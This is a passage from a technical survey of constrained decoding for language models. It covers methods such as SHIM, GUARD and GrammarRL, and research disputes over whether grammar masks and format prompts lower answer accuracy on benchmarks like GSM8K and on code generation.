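A small model can also learn to predict future validity from examples. SHIM, which Özgü and colleagues published in August 2026, uses information that the mask engine already has, namely the parser's state (the position in the grammar's rules), the lexer's state (the progress within an unfinished symbol) and the candidate next token. After `(bv` in one of their grammars, the parser has not yet received a complete operator, but the lexer has already narrowed the options to `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`.

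For each grammar, training works as follows:

1. The language model writes 1,000 outputs without a mask.
2. The parser reads each output and records its states and the next token at every step.
3. Every step gets the label of the finished output, valid or invalid.
4. A logistic regression or a small neural network learns to predict the label from the recorded information.

During generation, the system multiplies each permitted token's probability by the prediction. The mask still removes all invalid tokens, so SHIM cannot make an output invalid. Training takes at most five minutes once the outputs are available.

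With Mistral-7B-Instruct on 14 grammars for formulas on binary numbers, the logistic regression reduced the average KL divergence from 0.165 under masking to 0.038. It came closer to the target than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars. It was also slightly faster, taking 2.5 seconds per output compared with 3.0, probably because it avoided choices that force a long ending.

On database queries, the logistic regression lowered the divergence in three of four cases but raised it from 0.25 to 0.38 in the fourth, the only one that combined several tables. A version that used only the next token was much less reliable. In one case with several nearly identical column names, its divergence was 1.99, compared with 0.08 for masking.

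SHIM gives the same correction to any two prefixes that share the recorded states and the next token, even if the language model would continue them differently. It also needs enough valid outputs to learn from. In the earlier SQLite test, 2 of 500 unconstrained outputs were valid. At that rate, a training set of 1,000 outputs would contain about four valid files.

Özgü and colleagues compared distributions only over valid outputs that had appeared among 1,000 unconstrained samples, so their measure would not detect a method that often produced valid strings the model would hardly ever write by itself.

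### Training the language model toward the target

A developer can also train the language model to produce valid outputs more often, instead of adjusting the probabilities at each step. Kim and colleagues proved that such a model cannot match the constrained target exactly in general, but it can come close. Their method, GUARD, trains a copy of the model toward the target, then samples complete outputs from the copy and discards the invalid ones. It requires a program that checks finished outputs, but no mask or automaton.

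Let A be the share of the trained model's outputs that are valid. An accepted output has its probability under the trained model divided by A, which gives the identity

KL(target ‖ trained model) = KL(target ‖ accepted outputs) + log(1/A)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so reducing the divergence on the left lowers the upper bound on both the bias of the accepted outputs and the number of attempts.

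The simplest training method is to collect valid outputs from the original model and fine-tune on them, but this discards almost every sample when valid outputs are rare. Kim and colleagues instead sample from the model during training, so the share of valid samples grows. At the start, they prompt the model to satisfy the constraint so that it produces enough valid outputs to learn from.

In one test, Gemma-2B had to write 30 tokens containing the word "amazing". Training raised the share of valid outputs from 0.23% to 41.6%, which reduced the average number of attempts from 435 to 2.4. In another test, GPT-2 had to end a story with a very positive sentence after a sad opening, and training raised the share from 0.5% to 30.6%. Prompting alone also raised the share, but it distorted the outputs by leading the model to put "amazing" near the beginning. In the target distribution and the trained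 model's outputs, the word's position was spread fairly evenly over the text.

The first test used 800,000 samples for training. Plain rejection sampling would produce about 1,840 exact outputs from that many samples, so training saves computation only for someone who needs more outputs than that.

GrammarRL, which Tuccio and colleagues published in September 2026, instead trains a model to give better answers under a mask, without labeled examples. For each input, the model writes three masked samples, and a beam search adds a fourth candidate. A frozen copy of the original model scores each candidate in two ways. The direct reward is the average log-probability of the candidate's tokens given the input, without the mask. The reverse reward is the average log-probability of the input's tokens given the candidate, which is low if the answer has lost information. Reinforcement learning makes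 candidates with above-average rewards more likely.

GrammarRL does not lead to the constrained target distribution. If two valid answers have probabilities of 60% and 40% under the target, a faithful sampler returns them in that proportion, while GrammarRL favors whichever has the higher reward. A penalty for moving away from the original model reduces this bias but does not remove it. The method therefore suits users who want one good answer but not those who rely on output frequencies.

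Tuccio and colleagues tested Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation into sign-language notation, classification of scientific abstracts and finding names in text. Training raised scores by an average of 9.8 points out of 100 with greedy decoding under the same grammar. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.577 on finding names, about the same as sequential Monte Carlo with ten particles (0.578), but needed only one pass. For the largest model, training raised the score on that task from 0.752 to 0.787, but beam search with the untrained model reached 0.857.

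Both rewards were necessary. With only the reverse reward, the largest model's score for finding names fell to 0.597, well below its score before training. The training must be repeated for every new grammar. Tuccio and colleagues suggest using the trained model as the proposal in particle sampling, which might then need fewer samples to approximate the constrained target.

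## What masking does to the correctness of answers

A valid output that appears with exactly the right probability can still give the wrong answer. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether enforcing a format makes wrong answers more common. Most of their tests use questions with one known answer, such as the school math problems in the GSM8K benchmark.

### The first dispute

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared free text with formats such as JSON on five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. They obtained JSON in three ways: they used JSON mode, asked for the format in the prompt, or had the model answer freely and then convert its answer. JSON mode makes the output valid JSON, and they assumed it does so by masking.

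On three reasoning tasks, JSON mode usually scored lowest. Answering in free text and converting the answer afterward scored about the same as free text alone for most models. On classification tasks, such as choosing among 49 diagnoses for a patient, JSON mode often matched or beat free text, possibly because it limited the possible answers.

Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. In the Last Letter task, where the model joins the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer field before the reasoning field in every response, so it answered before it reasoned. Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with a newer service that enforces a full schema, and the gap was much smaller. The model scored 91.7% on GSM8K with the schema and 94.6% with free text. On Last Letter, it scored higher with the schema, at 86.1% compared with 83.1%.

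Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, objects that these comparisons changed the prompt along with the format. Kurt works for .txt, a company that sells structured generation software. In one JSON-mode test with Llama 3 8B, the prompt told the model to use "the tool" but didn't describe any tool or mention JSON or the required fields.

Kurt also questions the use of a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract the answers. On one set of recorded Last Letter outputs, measured accuracy varied by 26 points depending on the extraction method. It was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with Claude and 61% with a looser pattern.

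Kurt reran the Last Letter task on Llama 3 8B, using the same prompt with and without a mask. The mask raised accuracy from 73% to 77% in JSON and from 66% to 68% in a plain-text format. The test has only 150 questions, so the four-point gain in JSON is six questions. The mask also required exactly four letters, which rules out some wrong answers. The rerun is decent evidence that a mask need not lower accuracy, but it only weakly supports the claim that enforcing a format alone helps.

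Leaving the schema out of the prompt may by itself lower a model's score. *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, on dylancastillo.co, tested Google's Gemini on tracking objects as they changed places. The model scored 97.2% in free text and 86.2% when the service enforced a schema that was not in the prompt.

### Separating the prompt from the mask

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two effects separately. They tested six open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. They required answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and ran each prompt with and without a mask.

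Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. A statistically significant effect appeared in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of these it was already present with the prompt alone. This limits what a better sampler can achieve on such tasks, because correcting the bias of masking cannot recover accuracy already lost to the prompt.

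Three of the four commercial models in the study lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, but a mask greatly reduced the accuracy of one of them. On the mathematics problems, GPT-5.4 nano scored 2.7 points below free text when the prompts asked for XML, and 59.4 points below when a mask enforced it. With the mask, the model often filled the answer field with a statement that it would solve the problem, and did no calculation. The older GPT-5 nano lost only 1.6 points. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model on JSON and that the training did not carry over to other grammars.

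### How scoring can reverse the result

Masking never lowers the probability of a valid output that the mask permits. So if only valid outputs count as correct, and the mask permits all the correct ones, masking cannot lower accuracy for a given prompt. This also holds for greedy decoding. If the unmasked output is valid and the mask permits it, the mask removes none of its tokens, so the output stays the same.

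Masking can lower accuracy instead of raising it if the scoring also accepts invalid outputs. Suppose a prompt asks for JSON, but the model answers in prose 60% of the time. It is right in 90% of its prose answers and 50% of its JSON answers. A mask that rules out only the prose answers gives an accuracy of 50%. If only JSON counts, accuracy without the mask is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so the mask raises it by 30 points. If prose counts too, accuracy without the mask is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%, so the mask lowers it by 24 points.

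Lee and colleagues counted correct answers even when the output did not parse. On average, masking raised the share of outputs in the required format from 55.7% to 92.2% and lowered accuracy from 57.3% to 55.7%. A program that can read only the required format would have had far fewer usable answers without the mask.

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen and colleagues use the strict rule and reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that masking does not hurt a correct answer, but the proof takes the reasoning as fixed, so it covers only the final answer. They tested the claim on ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters. In one version, the model put its reasoning in a JSON field. In another, it reasoned in free text and gave only the answer in JSON. In a third, another model extracted the answer from the free text.

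With the same prompt and expected format, masking never lowered accuracy. Some gains came entirely from making outputs parseable. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on GSM8K in JSON rose from 0% to 86.7% with masking, because only 0.2% of its unmasked outputs parsed. The parsing rule rejected even correct JSON if it was inside a Markdown code block, which many programs would accept.

Other gains came from masks that specified more about the answer. When Llama 3 8B reasoned freely on the Last Letter task, enforcing JSON for its answer left accuracy at 53.6%. Requiring exactly four letters as well raised it to 71.0%. In one case, a model's reasoning correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y, but the model then miscopied them as "aaday". With the stricter mask, it wrote "aady".

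Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three cases for masks that restrict the reasoning itself. Accuracy is zero if the mask excludes every path to the correct answer, and 100% if it permits only such paths. A practical mask removes some paths that lead to the correct answer and some that don't, so accuracy can rise or fall. When they forced the reasoning to begin with "Let's think step by step" on problems from the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 62.2% to 55.6% for Qwen3.5-4B and rose from 81.9% to 84.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. Results varied by about three to six points between runs, so neither change is clear evidence of an effect.

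### Low-probability tokens and wrong paths

In *Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) argue that masks can push a model toward wrong answers. Suppose a model is about to write "The answer is 14" and gives an opening brace very little probability. The mask forces the brace, then a quotation mark and a field name. The model then chooses its answer as a continuation of text it would rarely have written without the mask.

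How far masking shifts the model's distribution depends on Zₜ, the total probability the model gives the permitted tokens at step t. The KL divergence of the masked next-token distribution from the model's own is log(1/Zₜ). For whole outputs, the divergence is the sum of these terms over all steps, averaged over outputs sampled with the mask. If the mask permits only an opening brace, and the model gives it probability 0.01, that step adds log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

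The probabilities depend on the text that the model has already seen, so their method changes that text:

1. The model writes a draft in free text, including its reasoning.
2. The model, or a smaller one, reads the question and the draft and writes the final output under the mask.

The mask is unchanged, but the model now only has to put a finished solution into the required format. If there are several drafts, the program can keep the output with the highest product of Zₜ.

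Reddy and colleagues tested six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. An answer counted only if it was both correct and valid. These are the percentages for four of the models:

| Model | Test | Prompt only | Mask | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K | 7.5 | 15.2 | 39.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 13.3 | 49.4 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 76.8 | 80.9 | 83.0 |
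| Qwen 2.5 14B | GSM8K | 91.1 | 86.4 | 95.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MATH500 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MATH500 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500 | 27.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | MATH500 | 47.0 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

The extra computation a draft requires does not explain the whole gain from drafting. Averaged over models, one draft followed by a masked output scored 78% on GSM8K and 42% on MATH500, while a majority vote over 13 masked outputs scored 73% and 37%.

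It is less clear that low-probability formatting tokens caused the original loss. A draft makes those tokens more probable, but it also lets the model solve the problem in its usual style, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. In one test, on symbolic mathematics, the masked model had to write a formula without reasoning first.

A large KL divergence from the model does not by itself indicate harm. Any sampler that returns only valid outputs must diverge from the model by at least log(1/P(V)), where P(V) is the model's probability of producing a valid output, and the constrained target diverges by exactly that amount. Reddy and colleagues prove that accuracy can change by at most √(KL/2). But if the mask forces a single brace to which the model gave probability 0.01, this bound is already 1.5, which is uninformative because accuracy cannot change by more than 1.

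The 14B model's GSM8K results are also puzzling. Under strict scoring, a complete mask with the same prompt should not have scored 4.7 points lower than the prompt alone. Either the prompts or sampling settings differed, or the mask excluded outputs that the scoring accepts. The symbolic task's materials contain one such mismatch. The prompt asks for markers in square brackets around the formula, but the grammar requires double angle brackets.

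### When the mask excludes likely programs

The evidence that the mask itself does harm is clearer for code. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* considers three sets of programs: those the model is likely to write, those the programming language accepts, and those the mask permits. If the mask is too strict, it excludes correct programs that the model would have written, and the model has to continue with less probable tokens.

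A strict mask does no harm if the model would not have generated the excluded programs. For example, a mask for Java 8 excludes many valid Java 25 programs, but this does not affect a model trained only on Java 8.

The researchers tested a mask that checks types in TypeScript but does not support several common features of the language, including calls to functions defined later in the program. Six models, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, wrote solutions to 159 small programming tasks, ten times each at three temperatures. Two of the models also attempted 390 tasks from a second benchmark.

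In every setting, the mask lowered the share of programs that passed their tests, and the drop was statistically significant in all but two. At temperature 0.1, Qwen 2.5 32B's pass rate fell from 82.3% to 72.3% and Gemma 2 2B's from 35.7% to 32.0%. Masked runs often reached the time or token limit, but only 3.5% of Qwen's did, so reaching a limit accounts for at most about a third of its ten-point loss.

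One task, counting the even and odd palindromes up to a given number, shows how the remaining errors can arise. Without a mask, the model called `isPalindrome` and defined it further down. The mask blocked that call because the function did not exist yet. After writing `is`, the model completed the name as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. Of the 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without a mask and that compiled, the checker rejected 982, or 23%.

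The researchers then trained two models to write programs that the checker accepts. On the 159 tasks, Qwen's masked score rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below its unmasked score of 82.0%. Gemma's masked and unmasked scores became almost equal, but mainly because the unmasked score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. These results are unsurprising because the training rewarded acceptance by the checker, not correctness.

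A second experiment used TOML, a simple format for configuration files, so that the researchers could write a complete grammar and then remove one feature at a time. These are the percentages of 100 tasks, averaged over ten runs, in which the output exactly matched the reference:

| Mask | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen3 Coder Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
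| No comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| No space before the equals sign | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most, because about 40% of the files that model generated without a mask had errors. Forbidding a space before the equals sign does not change what a TOML file can express, but it reduced the largest model's score from 62.5% to 1.9%. That model reached the 60-second limit in 86.5% of its runs. A faster implementation might have finished more of them, but the files might still have been wrong.

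The paper recommends first making a mask strict enough to guarantee correct code, then reducing what it wrongly excludes. Its measurements support the opposite order when the main goal is working programs. A strict mask can prevent the model from writing the correct program at all, whereas the compiler can still catch some errors that a permissive mask lets through.

### How far the designs explain the conflict

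Most of the disagreement disappears once we know what each test compared and how it treated invalid outputs.

| Test | What changed | Invalid outputs | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues | prompt and format | could count | usually lower on reasoning |
| Kurt, Last Letter | mask | could count in plain text | 2 to 4 points higher |
| Lee and colleagues | mask | could count | 1.6 points lower on average |
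| Nguyen and colleagues | mask | wrong | 0 to 87 points higher |
| Reddy and colleagues | draft before the mask | wrong | 1 to 25 points higher |
| *The Alignment Problem*, TypeScript | strict mask | wrong | 1 to 10 points lower |
| *The Alignment Problem*, TOML | complete mask | wrong | 0 to 17 points higher |

Differences between models and tasks explain some of the remaining variation. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) mostly used prompts without masks and found that JSON hardly affected the accuracy of four models on GSM8K. On harder competition problems, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 88.7% with free reasoning to 52.5% with a long JSON template. It scored 80.7% when the prompt asked for the same content in prose. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in all three cases.

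Fan concludes that a format does harm when the problem is already close to the limit of what the model can do. But Haiku lost much of its accuracy because its JSON answers hit the token limit. GPT-4o mini is better evidence, since it lost 28 points even with a token limit high enough to avoid this problem.

Lee and colleagues also tested Haiku 4.5 on competition mathematics and found no loss of accuracy from JSON. Their schema had only a reasoning field and an answer field, while Fan's template also required the known values, the approach and a check of each step. The two results are compatible if long templates cause the loss, and Fan found that the loss grew with the schema's complexity.

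### Reasoning before the format applies

The usual remedy is to let the model reason before the mask takes effect. CRANE, a 2025 method by Banerjee and colleagues, adds rules to the grammar that permit reasoning before the constrained part. According to Lee and colleagues, Banerjee and colleagues prove that a grammar with a finite set of outputs and no room for reasoning limits the model to problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Such a grammar gives the model only a bounded number of steps to compute the answer. In Fan's tests, GPT-4o mini solved 60% of the hard problems with free reasoning and 10% when the service forced it to reply with a function call alone.

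Reddy and colleagues point out that reasoning in the same output doesn't help if a program expects the required format from the first token. A draft avoids this problem because the program never receives it, but drafting requires a second call to a model. Lee and colleagues tested a similar two-step method, with and without a mask in the second step. Compared with asking for the format directly, the method significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and lowered it in 2. Letting the model think first in a hidden scratchpad improved accuracy in 43 combinations and lowered it in 11.

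*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only one call to the model. The model reasons without a mask until it generates a trigger token, and the mask then applies to the answer. A poorly chosen trigger can appear mid-reasoning and cut it short. In the team's later experiments, the trigger was the model's own end token, which it normally generates only when it has finished. The constrained answer added fewer than 15 tokens.

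With masks in place, Qwen3-1.7B scored 75.8% on GSM8K with the trigger method, 74.8% when a second model extracted the answer, and 63.4% when it reasoned inside JSON. The differences between methods were smaller for larger models. On the Last Letter task, Qwen3-8B scored highest when it reasoned inside JSON (79.6%, compared with 76.4% for the trigger method and 73.5% for extraction).

None of these methods helps if the mask forbids the right answer, as the TypeScript checker did, so the developer has to widen the grammar. This can be as simple as permitting optional spaces, or tokens that cross the boundary between grammar symbols. For a type checker, it can mean supporting a language feature that is hard to check one token at a time, such as calling a function before defining it. The checker cannot validate such a call until the model has written the definition.
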